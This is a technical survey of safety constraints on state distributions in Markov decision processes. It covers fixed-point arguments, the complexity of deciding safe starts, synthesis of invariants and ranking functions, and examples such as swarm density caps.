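Let W be the set of starts in H from which some policy keeps the distribution in H forever. For ordinary policies, W is convex: if x and y are in W, so is every mixture z = λx + (1 − λ)y. The controller treats the mass in each state as two parts, one from x and one from y, and gives each part the action probabilities of its own safe policy. Overall, it plays

π_z(a|s) = [λ x(s) π_x(a|s) + (1 − λ) y(s) π_y(a|s)] / z(s).

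The next distribution is then the same mixture of the two next distributions. It lies in H because H is convex, and the same argument applies at every later step.

In the three-state example with a floor of 1/4 on C, two possible starts are (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (5/8, 1/8, 1/4). Playing b in A with probability 1/4 from the first start, or 1/5 from the second, leads to (5/8, 1/8, 1/4). The even mixture of the two starts is (9/16, 1/16, 3/8), and the formula gives a probability of 2/9, which leads to the same distribution. The plain average of 1/4 and 1/5 would be slightly too high, because more than half of the mixture's mass in A comes from the second start, where the probability is 1/5.

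W is also closed, by the same compactness argument that shows why, if no safe policy exists, the linear program for some finite horizon is infeasible.

### From a safe start to a fixed distribution

For each μ in W, let F(μ) be the set of distributions in W that the controller can reach from μ in one step. This set has three useful properties:

- It is never empty, because the distribution that follows a safe start under a safe policy is itself a safe start.
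- It is convex, because both W and the set of distributions reachable in one step are convex.
- It respects limits. If starts μ_k converge to μ, and points ν_k of F(μ_k) converge to ν, then ν is in F(μ).

Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1941 that any such map on a non-empty, convex, closed and bounded set has a point μ* that belongs to its own image F(μ*). Some stationary policy therefore leaves μ* unchanged. Conversely, any fixed distribution in H is a safe start, since the policy that fixes it keeps it in H forever. So a safe start exists exactly when H contains a fixed distribution of some stationary policy.

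Akshay and colleagues mention that Tiwari used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem for a similar problem without actions. Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous map that sends each point to a single point. When the controller has a choice, F(μ) contains many points, which Kakutani's theorem allows.

Long-run averages lead to the same conclusion without a fixed-point theorem. For any run that stays in H forever, let ρ_T(s,a) be the average probability of the pair (s,a) over the first T steps. The state shares of ρ_T lie in H, and ρ_T satisfies the flow equations for long-run averages up to an error of at most 1/T in each state. Some subsequence of the ρ_T converges to a limit that satisfies the equations exactly, and the state shares of this limit are a fixed distribution in H.

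A designer who can choose the starting distribution can therefore satisfy a constraint on states at every step if and only if some policy satisfies the same constraint on long-run averages. The two kinds of constraint differ greatly when the starting distribution is given.

### The linear program for a free start

Searching for a fixed distribution means solving the long-run occupancy program with the added constraint that the state shares of ρ lie in H. ρ must also satisfy the program's flow equations for long-run averages.

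*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) traces the flow equations to a 1960 linear program by Manne and shows that the fixed distributions form a polytope. When the starting distribution is free, MDPs with several recurrent classes don't need the extra variables that link long-run averages to the starting distribution, because any solution can serve as its own starting distribution.

Akshay and colleagues (2023) state that the 2018 solution does not provide a policy, and they instead treat the action probabilities as unknowns, which makes the equations quadratic. This is unnecessary because dividing ρ(s,a) by ρ(s) gives the policy.

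The problem is P-complete, so dividing the work among many processors probably would not speed up the worst cases dramatically. To prove hardness, Akshay and colleagues use an MDP whose only action keeps the system in its current state. The distribution then never changes, so a safe start exists exactly when H is non-empty. When H is given by linear inequalities, checking this means deciding whether they have a solution, which is P-hard. The proof doesn't carry over to an H given by its corners, because a polytope with at least one corner is never empty.

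The fixed distributions of the three-state example are the steady states found earlier, (1 − 3y, y, 2y) with y at most 1/4, so C's share is at most 1/2. For each y, the policy that keeps the distribution fixed plays b with probability p = y/(1 − 3y).

| Safe set H | Possible y | A safe start | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ(C) ≥ 1/4 | 1/8 to 1/4 | (5/8, 1/8, 1/4) | 1/5 |
| μ(C) ≥ 1/2 | 1/4 | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | 1 |
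| μ(C) ≥ 0.51 | none | none | – |
| μ(C) ≥ 0.4 and μ(B) ≤ 0.15 | none | none | – |

For a floor of 0.51, a direct calculation confirms that no start works. At most everything in A can move to B, and substituting this into the update equations gives

μ_{t+2}(C) ≤ 1 − ½(μ_t(C) + μ_{t+1}(C)).

Under any policy, if the share of C is above 1/2 at two consecutive steps, it is below 1/2 at the next step. Every starting distribution therefore violates the floor by step 2.

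In the last row, H contains many distributions, such as (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), and a safe start exists under either limit alone. No start is safe under both limits, because every fixed distribution has twice as much in C as in B. If B never holds more than 0.15, the share in C drops below 0.4 by step 3 at the latest.

### Safe sets that are not convex

Akshay and colleagues (2023) point out that the fixed-point argument works for any closed, convex H. So a safe set with curved sides, such as a ball around a target distribution, still has a safe start exactly when it contains a fixed distribution.

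Convexity is essential, though. In the two-state cycle, suppose H requires the share of state 1 to be at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. A start in state 1 is safe forever, because the share alternates between 1 and 0. But the only fixed distribution is (1/2, 1/2), which is outside H. Solving a separate linear program for each of the two pieces of H works for occupancy constraints but gives the wrong answer here, because the distribution can jump from one piece to the other.

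Even without a choice of actions, general shapes make the problem harder. *On the Complexity of the Escape Problem for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021) studies whether every start in a set K eventually leaves K under a single linear map. If the answer is no, some start is safe. For closed and bounded sets described by polynomial inequalities, the problem is as hard as deciding certain sentences of the form "there exist real numbers such that for all real numbers...". Requiring the distribution to stay concentrated on a few states also makes H non-convex, since a mixture of two concentrated distributions can be spread out. One version of this requirement is a cap on entropy, for which *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Akshay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) proves that even an approximate answer from a given start is NP-hard to find.

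### A single step decides the question for every start

Safe policies exist from every start in H exactly when the controller can stay in H for one step from every point of H. If it can, each step ends at a point of H from which it can stay for another step, and so on forever. If it cannot do so from some point, that point is an unsafe start. It is therefore enough to check one step from each point, without considering the infinite horizon that makes the problem difficult for a given start.

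With d(s,a) again standing for the probability of being in s and taking action a, the condition is as follows. For every μ, there are numbers d(s,a) ≥ 0 such that, if μ lies in H, then

- Σ_a d(s,a) = μ(s) for each state s, and
- the next distribution, Σ_{s,a} P(s'|s,a) d(s,a), lies in H.

Logicians call this a quantified linear implication. Akshay and colleagues apply a theorem of Wojciechowski, Eirinakis and Subramani, which shows that deciding such an implication is in coNP when it has one block of "for all" followed by one block of "there are". *On the complexity of quantified linear systems* (Ruggieri, Eirinakis and colleagues, 2014) shows that quantified statements with no implication, just a list of linear inequalities, take only polynomial time to decide.

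Convexity gives a more direct proof of the coNP bound. By the mixing formula, the starting distributions from which one step can stay in H form a convex set. If this set contained every corner of H, it would contain all of H, so whenever the answer is no, some corner of H lies outside the set. That corner is the short certificate that coNP requires. It has a short description because it is the solution of a small system of linear equations, and one linear program verifies that every action from it leads out of H.

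With a floor of 1/4 on C, the safe set has three corners:

| Corner (A, B, C) | Share of C one step later |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 |
| (0, 3/4, 1/4) | 7/8 |
| (3/4, 0, 1/4) | 1/8 |

The last corner fails immediately. Lowering the floor does not help, because for any positive floor f, the corner (1 − f, 0, f) has only f/2 in C at the next step.

A second inequality does help. Suppose the designer also requires μ(B) + ½μ(C) ≥ 1/4, the condition that the backward map produced. The new safe set has four corners, and each of them passes:

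| Corner (A, B, C) | Share of C one step later | Probability of b needed in A |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | A is empty |
| (0, 3/4, 1/4) | 7/8 | A is empty |
| (5/8, 1/8, 1/4) | 1/4 | at least 1/5 |
| (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 1/4 | at least 1/4 |

Whether a policy can work for every starting distribution therefore depends on exactly which distributions the specification includes. If no policy works for all of them, the designer may be able to make one possible by excluding those from which every policy would fail.

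The yeast example, where the share of high-concentration cells must stay between 1/4 and 1/2, passes this test unchanged. The corners of its safe set H, written as (high, medium, low), are (1/4, 3/4, 0), (1/4, 0, 3/4), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2). One step on saline takes the high share to 0.275, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.5 respectively, all within the range. Always using saline is therefore safe for every starting distribution in H. One step on sorbitol from (1/4, 0, 3/4) would lower the high share to 0.15, which is outside the range.

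No calculation is needed if every state has an action that stays in that state with probability 1, as for the robots on the grid. The controller can then keep any distribution in H unchanged, so every starting distribution in H is safe.

### How the problem encodes logical formulas

The smallest violation of H that the controller can achieve at the next step is a convex function of the start μ, so it is largest at a corner of H. Maximizing a convex function over a polytope is hard in general, because there can be exponentially many corners and a search that moves between neighbouring corners can get stuck at one that is not the worst.

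Akshay and colleagues prove that this problem is hard by a reduction from 3-CNF formulas, the kind used in 3-SAT. They turn a formula into an MDP and a safe set such that every starting distribution is safe exactly when no assignment makes the formula true.

Suppose the formula has n variables and k clauses, and let m be the larger of n and k. Each variable x_i has a state X_i, whose share in H can be anything from 0 to 1/(10m). A share of 0 stands for "false" and the maximum stands for "true". No action changes these shares, so the starting distribution fixes an assignment, and the controller has to respond to it.

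A supply state S always holds 1/10 of the total. For each variable x_i and clause j, there are two actions in S, α for "x_i is true" and β for "x_i is false". The remaining states measure how much the controller uses each action. Equations and inequalities on those states restrict the controller in four ways:

- It must put a total weight of 1/(20m) on the actions for each variable.
- The weight it gives to a clause must be the same for all variables.
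- It must use α for true variables and β for false ones.
- It may not use an action that would make a term of its clause true.

To stay in H, the controller must therefore give positive weight to some clause and confirm, variable by variable, that every term of that clause is false. It can do so exactly when the assignment makes some clause false. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every assignment makes some clause false. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the corresponding start has no next step in H.

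The requirement to use α for true variables shows how a linear inequality can enforce a logical rule. Action α sends half of the mass it acts on to a state Y_i, and β sends half to a state Z_i. The set H requires

μ(Y_i) + μ(Z_i) = 1/(400m) and 0 ≤ μ(X_i) − 20μ(Y_i) ≤ 1/(20m).

If μ(X_i) = 0, μ(Y_i) must also be 0, so the controller can't use α. If μ(X_i) = 1/(10m), μ(Y_i) must be at least 1/(400m), which leaves no probability mass for Z_i and rules out β.

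Starts with shares strictly between the two extremes need a separate argument. The inequality leaves enough room to treat a share of at most 1/(20m) as false and a larger one as true, so if the formula is unsatisfiable, these starts are safe too. (The paper's appendix has true and false the wrong way round at this point, while the main text is correct.)

If a formula's only clause is "x or x or x", m is 1. A start with a share of 1/10 in X forces the controller to use α, but α would make the clause true, so there is no legal next step. This start corresponds to the assignment that satisfies the formula. Adding the clause "not x or not x or not x" makes the formula unsatisfiable. The controller can then point to the added clause when x is true and the original clause when x is false, so every start is safe.

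### What a list of corners changes

If the input lists the corners of H, the problem is in P because the designer can test the corners one by one with linear programs. Each program has one unknown for each state-action pair and one for the weight of each corner, and it requires the next distribution to equal the weighted average of the corners. With 10 states, three actions per state and 100 corners, the designer solves 100 programs with 130 unknowns each.

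This doesn't contradict the coNP-hardness, because the list of corners can be exponentially longer than the list of inequalities. In the construction for formulas, the shares of the X_i vary independently, so H has at least 2^n corners, which is more than a billion for a formula with 30 variables.

A specification with few limits also has few corners. If H adds m inequalities to the basic conditions on probabilities, each corner of H satisfies n − 1 of the n + m inequalities with equality. The number of corners is at most the number of ways to choose these n − 1 inequalities, which is polynomial in n for fixed m. For example, with 1,000 states and a cap on one of them, H has only 1,998 corners. At each corner, the capped state has either probability zero or its maximum, and one of the other 999 states has the remaining probability. Hard cases arise only when the number of limits grows with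 the number of states, such as when every state has a cap.

For a free start, the form of H makes little difference, because a linear program can use either one.

### State-blind policies

The mixing formula doesn't work for state-blind policies, since it generally requires different action probabilities in different states. Akshay and colleagues show the consequence with four states and two actions:

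- Action α moves everything in s4 to s1 and leaves the other states unchanged.
- Action β moves everything in s3 to s2 and leaves the other states unchanged.

All the mass must stay in s3 and s4, so H is the line segment between those two states. Always playing α is safe if all the mass starts in s3, and always playing β is safe if it all starts in s4. But if half the mass starts in each, every mixture of α and β moves half of the total out of s3 and s4 in one step. Only the two ends of the segment are safe, so the set of safe starting distributions isn't convex, and testing just the ends gives the wrong answer. An ordinary policy avoids this by playing α in s3 and β in s4.

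The fixed-distribution test also fails. A counterexample has states 1 and 2 and a trap state that the system can never leave. Action α moves the system from 1 to 2 and from 2 into the trap. Action β moves it from 2 to 1 and from 1 into the trap. The safety constraint is that the trap stays empty. Starting in state 1, the state-blind sequence α, β, α, β, ... satisfies this constraint forever. But no state-blind policy has a fixed distribution that leaves the trap empty, because such a distribution would need mass in both states, and any action probabilities would then send some of it into the trap.

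Akshay and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether a safe start exists for state-blind policies if H may exclude part of its boundary. They prove this by simulating two-counter machines, simple programs that can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it and test whether it is zero. No algorithm can decide whether such a machine halts from every starting configuration.

A counter value c becomes a share of 1/(1000 · 2^c) in a state C, so adding 1 to the counter means halving that share. The safe set forces the halving in the following way:

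1. The action for the current instruction has a weight of 1/10. It sends a quarter of C to a checking state, which therefore receives μ(C)/40.
2. Another action, with weight w, acts on a supply state that holds 1/10 of the total. It sends a fortieth of the supply to another checking state and half of it to C, which are shares of w/400 and w/20.
3. H requires the two checking states to have equal shares, so w = 10μ(C), and the new share of C is μ(C)/2.

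For example, if the counter is 2, C holds 1/4000. The controller has to choose w = 1/400, after which C holds 1/8000, which represents 3. Similar equations handle subtraction, the test for zero and the current line of the program. When the machine halts, no next step stays in H. A safe start therefore exists exactly when the machine runs forever from some configuration.

The simulation depends on the policy being state-blind, so that each action has the same weight in every state. The equations can measure the weight of the instruction's action in the supply state, where it is 1/10, so its weight in C must also be 1/10. An ordinary policy could use a different weight in C and get the arithmetic wrong without leaving H.

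The excluded boundary consists of the distributions in which a counter state has a share of 0. Such a share would represent an infinite counter, from which the simulation might continue forever even though the real machine always halts. The theorem does not cover closed sets, and a reduction from the same halting problem could not cover them. For a closed H, a computer can confirm that no safe start exists by checking longer and longer horizons, since each check is a decidable question about polynomials. No search can similarly confirm that a two-counter machine halts from every configuration.

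If every start must be safe, the problem is decidable even for state-blind policies, because it still reduces to checking a single step. From a start μ, the controller can reach the weighted averages of the distributions μM_α, where M_α is the transition matrix of action α. If none of these averages lies in H, some hyperplane separates them from H, so Akshay and colleagues search for a start and a hyperplane with every μM_α on one side and every corner of H on the other. When the input lists the corners, the existence of such a pair can be written as a polynomial-size statement in the existential theory of the reals, so the problem is in PSPACE. When the input gives H as inequalities, the statement may have to include a condition for each of exponentially many corners, which leads to their EXPTIME bound.

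The conditions on the corners can be replaced using Farkas' lemma: no mixture of actions keeps μ in H if and only if the inequalities of H have a non-negative weighted sum that every μM_α violates. In the four-state example, the inequalities μ(s1) ≤ 0 and μ(s2) ≤ 0 add up to μ(s1) + μ(s2) ≤ 0, which both α and β violate by 1/2 from the even split. A statement of polynomial size can express that such a start and such weights exist, so the problem is in PSPACE for inequalities too.

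It is also coNP-hard, because all the relevant choices in the construction for formulas happen in one state, where a state-blind policy can do as much as any other. Requiring every start to be safe, rather than at least one, therefore makes the problem easier for state-blind policies but harder for ordinary policies.

### What the two answers imply for a given start

The two answers settle whether a given start in H is safe when no start in H is safe or when every start is. When some starts are safe and others are not, the Positivity-hard part of the question remains. This happens in the ergodic chain that encodes the sequence 1, 2, 0, −4, ... when state 1 has a floor of 1/3. The chain's uniform limit is a fixed distribution that meets the floor exactly, so some start is safe. From the corner (1/3, 2/3, 0), the share of state 1 falls to 1/4 after one step, so not every start is safe. A start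 in state 1 fails at step 3, but neither calculation shows this.

The negative test becomes stronger if it includes the starting distribution. The linear program of Hordijk and Kallenberg does this, and if it has no solution with state frequencies in H, no policy is safe from the given start. In the earlier example, "move" leads from s to t permanently, and we now require s to hold at least 0.3 at every step. The split (1/2, 1/2) is a safe start. A start with 0.2 in s and 0.8 in t is already outside H, and the program also shows that waiting would not help, because the long-run average share of s can be at most 0.2.

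To confirm that a given start is safe, the designer can look for a nearby distribution μ* that some policy keeps fixed. Under that policy, the distance between μ_t and μ* never grows. So if H consists of caps and floors on single states, and μ* satisfies each with a margin at least as large as its distance from the start, the policy is safe forever. For example, with a floor of 1/4 on C, the distribution (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) has a margin of 1/4 and the uniform start is 1/6 away from it, so "always b" is safe from that start.

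A linear program can search for such a μ*, because the fixed-distribution equations are linear and extra variables can represent the absolute values in the distance. This search misses some safe starts, such as (0, 3/4, 1/4), which is too far from every fixed distribution that has enough margin.

When a designer controls only part of the starting distribution, adding the restrictions on the start to the program for a free start can leave it with no solution even though a safe start exists. Suppose B must be empty at first and C must always have at least 1/4. The only fixed distribution with an empty B has everything in A, so the restricted program has no solution. But (1/2, 0, 1/2) is a safe start because playing b with probability 1/4 in the first step leads to (5/8, 1/8, 1/4), and playing it with probability 1/5 from then on keeps the distribution there.

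The restriction on the starting distribution should be added as a constraint on d_0 in the finite-horizon program that ends at a fixed distribution. Here, that program has a solution for T = 1. No such program can settle every case, because the problem becomes Positivity-hard again when the restriction allows only one starting distribution.

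## Proving safety with invariants

A policy can be safe from a given start even though its distributions never repeat and never settle on a fixed one. For example, a short induction proved that the policy holding B at exactly 1/4 is safe. Such proofs use an inductive invariant, a set I of distributions that the policy never leaves once inside it. If I contains the start and lies within H, the policy is safe forever. The designer then checks one step from every point of I instead of infinitely many steps from one start.

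### Which safe policies have a simple invariant

Akshay and colleagues (2023) prove that every safe distribution-dependent policy has an inductive invariant, the set {μ_0, μ_1, μ_2, ...} of all distributions the policy produces. This invariant doesn't help in practice, because checking that it lies within H is the original problem. A useful invariant needs a short description, such as a few linear inequalities.

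A stationary policy always has an invariant of this kind if its chain is ergodic and its limit lies strictly inside H. There is then a cut-off T such that, from any start, the distribution is in H at step T and every later step. Let I be the set of distributions from which the policy stays in H at steps 0 to T − 1. From a distribution in I, steps 1 to T − 1 are safe by the definition of I and step T is safe by the cut-off, so the distribution after one step is also in I. If H is defined by m inequalities, I needs at most mT. Linear invariants therefore cover every ergodic chain that the convergence cut-off covers, though they may need very many inequalities when convergence is slow.

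On the boundary, a safe policy may have no polytope as an invariant. For example, the sequence 5^t(1 + cos θt) with cos θ = 3/5 is always positive, and Vahanwala's method encodes it in an ergodic chain with four states. Three numbers (a, x, y) describe the difference between a distribution of this chain and the limit. Each step shrinks all three by the same factor and rotates (x, y) by θ. Up to scale, the run starts at (1, 1, 0), and the constraint is a + x ≥ 0.

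Since θ is not a rational multiple of π, the rotations bring (x, y) arbitrarily close to every direction. An invariant within H can therefore contain only points with a ≥ √(x² + y²), and a polytope that contains the whole run would have to contain all such points near the limit. These points form a round cone, which no finite number of flat sides can bound. The quadratic inequality a² ≥ x² + y², together with a ≥ 0, describes the cone and proves the policy safe. Akshay and colleagues explain how to extend their search from linear to polynomial inequalities, and the extended search could handle this case.

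### A floor of 1/4 on C

Under "always b" from the uniform start, the share of C stays at or above 1/4. The set H = {μ(C) ≥ 1/4} is not itself an invariant, because it contains (3/4, 0, 1/4), from which the share of C drops to 1/8. Akshay and colleagues add a second inequality, μ(A) ≤ μ(C), which excludes that point.

Write μ' for the distribution after μ. Under "always b", μ'(A) = ½μ(C) and μ'(C) = μ(B) + ½μ(C). Since the shares sum to 1, two identities follow:

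- μ'(C) − μ'(A) = μ(B)
- μ'(C) − ¼ = ¼(μ(C) − μ(A)) + ¾μ(B).

If μ(A) ≤ μ(C), neither right-hand side is negative, so both inequalities hold again at the next step. They hold for the uniform initial distribution, so they hold at every step. The same proof works for any other initial distribution that satisfies both.

No single inequality would have been enough to prove safety, whatever the policy. If a set described by one inequality lies within H and contains the uniform start, its straight edge must pass between that start and the distributions with less than 1/4 in C. Every such set also contains (3/5, 0, 2/5), and from there the share of C falls to 1/5, which is too low to stay within H.

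### Searching for a policy and its invariant together

Akshay and colleagues turn this kind of proof into an algorithm that searches for a stationary policy and a linear invariant I together. The designer chooses N, the number of inequalities I may have in addition to the basic conditions on probabilities. The algorithm has four steps.

1. **Templates.** It introduces an unknown p(s,a) for the probability of each action in each state, and n + 1 unknown coefficients for each of the N inequalities.
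2. **Constraints.** It writes down what these unknowns must satisfy. The p(s,a) are probabilities, I contains μ_0, every distribution in I also lies in H, and every distribution in I leads to another one in I.
3. **Farkas' lemma.** The last two conditions begin with "for every distribution", which solvers handle badly. By Farkas' lemma, some linear inequalities with at least one solution imply another exactly when a non-negative weighted sum of them gives it, possibly with some slack. The algorithm replaces each "for every" with unknown weights.
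4. **Solving.** It passes the resulting polynomial equations and inequalities to a general-purpose solver.

The identities for the floor on C are an example of what the third step looks for. They use a weight of 1/4 on μ(C) − μ(A) ≥ 0 and 3/4 on μ(B) ≥ 0. Anyone can check such a proof with simple arithmetic, however long the solver took to find it.

The equations are hard to solve because they contain products of unknowns. The coefficients of I multiply the action probabilities when the algorithm works out the next distribution, and they multiply the weights from Farkas' lemma. If the policy is given, the first product disappears but the second remains, so even checking a fixed policy this way is a nonlinear problem.

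The algorithm is sound, meaning that any policy it returns is safe, and the invariant is the proof. It is also relatively complete, meaning that if some stationary policy has a linear invariant that proves it safe, the algorithm finds such a policy and invariant once N is large enough. The designer doesn't know in advance how large N has to be. Akshay and colleagues write out the constraints of the floor example for N = 1 and, after the third step, have 27 constraints on 21 unknowns. By the argument above, that system has no solution, and the search succeeds only when N is at least 2. If no N works, as for the four-state chain with the round cone, the designer can keep raising N forever.

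For each N, the search runs in PSPACE, measured in the size of the MDP, the description of H and N. This is consistent with the Positivity-hardness of the original problem, because a failed search for one N does not determine whether the start is safe.

### Policies that respond to the distribution

A second algorithm in the same paper searches for distribution-dependent policies. Each action probability is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are linear in μ. In each state, the numerators must be non-negative and add up to the denominator, which must be at least 1 everywhere in I to avoid division by zero.

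This template includes the policy that keeps B at exactly 1/4, which plays b in A with probability 1/(4μ(A)). The tool of Akshay and colleagues found it, along with the invariant μ(A) ≥ 1/4 and μ(B) = 1/4. (Their table of results has the two actions the wrong way round.)

To remove the fractions, the algorithm multiplies each inequality by the denominators. The result is no longer linear in μ, so Farkas' lemma does not apply. The algorithm uses Handelman's theorem instead, which concerns a polynomial that is strictly positive on a polytope. Such a polynomial is always a non-negative weighted sum of products of the inequalities that define the polytope. In the example, the condition that A still holds at least 1/4 after the next step becomes

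2 μ(A) (μ(A) − ¼) ≥ 0,

after multiplication by 4μ(A). The left side is twice the product of two quantities that are non-negative in I, which proves the condition.

The method can miss a proof because the right policy may not be a fraction of the required form. It can also miss one because the conditions only require polynomials to be non-negative, while Handelman's theorem guarantees a weighted sum only for strictly positive ones. The polynomial in the example is zero at μ(A) = 1/4 and can still be written as such a sum, but this is not always possible. For example, (x − ½)² is non-negative for x between 0 and 1, but it is not a non-negative weighted sum of products of x and 1 − x, because all of those products are positive at x = ½, where the square is zero.

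The last reason is that the theorem doesn't limit how many factors the products may need, so the designer must choose a limit K. For (x − ½)² + 0.01, K must be at least 25. With ten inequalities, there are already 1,001 products of up to four factors, and each adds an unknown weight, so large values of K are impractical. For a fixed K, the algorithm is sound and runs in PSPACE, but it has no completeness guarantee like the one for stationary policies.

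### From PSPACE to the counting hierarchy

Both PSPACE bounds come from the final step, which is a case of the existential theory of the reals. Any better bound for that theory would also apply to the search for invariants.

*Hilbert's Nullstellensatz is in the Counting Hierarchy* (Andrews, Garg and Schost, February 2026) placed the corresponding problem for complex numbers in the counting hierarchy. Whether the same is true for real numbers was still unknown in June, when *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (2026) called this the most exciting open question in the area. Two AI proofs answered it that autumn: the OpenAI result on existential–universal sentences in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, and Meiburg (2026), *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, which ChatGPT wrote almost entirely.

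The first level of the counting hierarchy contains the problems that a majority vote over exponentially many quick checks can decide. At each further level, the checks may use answers to problems in the level below. Meiburg places the existential theory of the reals in the fourth level, whereas OpenAI's version places it in the 26th. For a given N, deciding whether a stationary policy with a linear invariant exists is therefore in the fourth level too, and so is the search based on Handelman's theorem for fixed K.

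The October result improves the bound, although nobody has proved that the hierarchy, which lies entirely inside PSPACE, is smaller than PSPACE.

The new proofs also cover sentences of the form "there exist numbers such that for all numbers...". The conditions on a policy and its invariant have this form before Farkas' lemma or Handelman's theorem removes the "for all". Meiburg's bound for such sentences is level 35, so for stationary policies it is better to apply Farkas' lemma first.

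For distribution-dependent policies, solving these sentences directly with an exact procedure would find every policy and invariant that fit the templates, including those that Handelman's theorem misses for every K. Such procedures have existed for decades, so the template problem is decidable, but they are far too slow for systems of this size. The second algorithm therefore gives up completeness for speed.

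### Five test models

Akshay and colleagues tried their two algorithms on five models, using an ordinary desktop computer:

| Model | Run time | Inequalities in I | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| three-state example, B exactly 1/4 | 3 s, with hints | 3 | 92 |
| chain of ten states | 10 s | 2 | 69 |
| two separate two-state systems | 3 s | 3 | 60 |
| PageRank | 3 s | 2 | 44 |
| drug in the body | 2 s | 2 | 44 |

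The ten-state chain moves from each state to the next. From state 10 it goes back to state 9 or stays, with probability 1/2 each. Starting from the uniform distribution, state 10 must always hold at least 1/10. The solver found the invariant

μ(9) + μ(10) ≥ 1/5 and μ(10) ≥ 1/10.

Nothing leaves states 9 and 10, so their total share never falls. At the next step, state 10's share is μ(9) + ½μ(10), which is at least half that total and hence at least 1/10. The proof doesn't use states 1 to 8, and a good invariant often involves only a small part of the system.

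The run times are of little use for predicting how long larger problems would take. For the three-state example, Akshay and colleagues gave the solver the correct values of eight of the 92 unknowns, because its run time otherwise depended heavily on how it was initialised. More generally, restarting the same calculation with a different random seed could change the run time from seconds to hours. Adding facts that the constraints already implied sometimes made the solver drastically faster. In addition, three of the five models are Markov chains, which have no policy to find.

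### When H itself is the invariant

The products of unknowns disappear if the designer already knows the invariant. The simplest choice is H itself. The designer must then determine whether one stationary policy keeps the distribution in H from every start in H.

Suppose H consists of the distributions with μ·g_j ≤ h_j for j = 1, ..., m, where each g_j is a known vector and each h_j a known number. The policy must ensure that μ M_π g_j ≤ h_j for every μ in H and every j. If H is not empty, Farkas' lemma says that this is true exactly when there are weights y_jk ≥ 0 and numbers z_j of either sign such that

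- (M_π g_j)(s) ≤ Σ_k y_jk g_k(s) + z_j for each state s, and
- Σ_k y_jk h_k + z_j ≤ h_j.

One direction follows from multiplying the first line by μ(s) and adding over all states, which gives μ M_π g_j ≤ Σ_k y_jk (μ·g_k) + z_j. For μ in H, the right side is at most Σ_k y_jk h_k + z_j, which is at most h_j by the second line.

The entries of M_π are linear in the action probabilities, and the weights multiply only known numbers. The constraints are therefore linear in the unknowns, so a linear program can find a suitable policy or prove that none exists. It has one unknown per state-action pair, plus m² + m for the weights. If H is given as a list of corners, the designer instead requires the policy to send each corner to a weighted average of the corners. This condition is also linear, so both versions of the problem are in P.

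In the three-state example, suppose the caps are 0.7 on A and 0.2 on B. For A's cap, we put weight ½ − p on that cap and set z = ½. The second condition becomes 0.7(½ − p) + ½ ≤ 0.7, so p must be at least 3/14. For B's cap, we put weight p on A's cap, which gives 0.7p ≤ 0.2, so p can be at most 2/7. Any p from about 0.214 to 0.286 keeps both caps satisfied forever from any starting distribution that meets them.

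The designer can also specify a resting point μ*, because the equations μ* M_π = μ* are linear in the policy once μ* is fixed. Here the target (4/7, 1/7, 2/7) requires p = 1/4, which is in the allowed range. The chain is ergodic for this p, so the system approaches the target from every starting distribution and stays within both caps on the way.

This problem is in P, although deciding whether every start in H has a safe policy is coNP-complete when H is given as inequalities. Requiring one fixed policy for all starts is a stronger condition than allowing a different policy for each, but it is much easier to check. For example, let H = {μ(A) ≥ 1/4, μ(B) = 1/4}. Every start in H has a safe policy, which plays b with probability 1/(4μ(A)). No single p equals 1/(4μ(A)) for every start, so the linear program has no solution.

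When H fails the test, a smaller set inside it may pass. For example, H = {μ(C) ≥ 1/4} fails, but adding the constraint μ(B) + ½μ(C) ≥ 1/4 gives a set that any stationary policy with p ≥ 1/4 preserves. The new constraint holds at the next step if pμ(A) + ½μ(B) + ¼μ(C) is at least 1/4. This sum exceeds 1/4 by (p − ¼)μ(A) + ¼μ(B), which is nonnegative when p ≥ 1/4. A designer can therefore guess a set I within H, or take one from the backward map, and then use the linear program to find a policy.

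An invariant can also be used when the initial distribution lies outside I. Akshay and colleagues suggest computing the first few steps explicitly and requiring an invariant only after that. If I is known, the linear program for a fixed horizon can compute these steps, with the added constraint that the last distribution lies in I. The policy then varies with time until the distribution reaches I and is stationary afterwards.

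### Density limits for swarms

Caps on single states are the most common form of H in work on swarms and controlled chains. Aristotle Arapostathis, Ratnesh Kumar and Sekhar Tangirala studied these caps, written as a vector of upper bounds on the state distribution, in *Controlled Markov Chains with Safety Upper Bound* (2003). Mahmoud El Chamie, Yue Yu and Behçet Açıkmeşe treated the search for randomized policies under such caps as a convex problem in *Convex Synthesis of Randomized Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with Density Safety Upper Bound Constraints* (2016). The linear program above includes caps as the special case where each g_j picks out one state.

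*Distributional Reachability Analysis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Kaza, 2025) describes a swarm of 100 drones on a 10 × 10 grid with launch pads, delivery zones and no-fly zones. Wind may carry a drone off course. Tracking every drone separately would require 100^100 joint states, while the state distribution has only 100 entries.

Suppose each cell may hold at most 5% of the swarm and each drone has five actions. The linear program then has 500 action probabilities and 10,100 other unknowns, which is a routine size. H has about 5 × 10^20 corners, too many to test one at a time.

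A stationary policy also suits a swarm because each drone needs to know only its own cell, not where the others are. If a disturbance moves the swarm to a different distribution that still meets the caps, the same policy remains safe.

### Reaching a target safely

An invariant can show that something bad never happens, but not that the system ever reaches a target set. To prove that too, Akshay and colleagues (2024) add a ranking function R, which assigns a number to each distribution. R must stay non-negative on the invariant I and fall by at least 1 at every step until the distribution reaches the target set. R cannot keep falling forever without becoming negative, so the system must reach the target, and I only needs to be inductive until it does.

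Suppose the three-state system starts from the uniform distribution and plays "always a". At least 90% must reach A, with never more than 60% in C on the way. The inequalities μ(C) ≤ 0.6 and μ(B) + ½μ(C) ≤ 0.6 give an invariant, and

R(μ) = 30μ(B) + 20μ(C)

is a ranking function. One step lowers it by 10(1 − μ(A)), which is more than 1 as long as A has less than 90%. R starts at about 16.7, so the system needs at most 16 steps. It actually needs four. The bound is loose because the remaining distance halves at every step after the first, and a linear function that has to fall by 1 near the target falls by much more earlier on.

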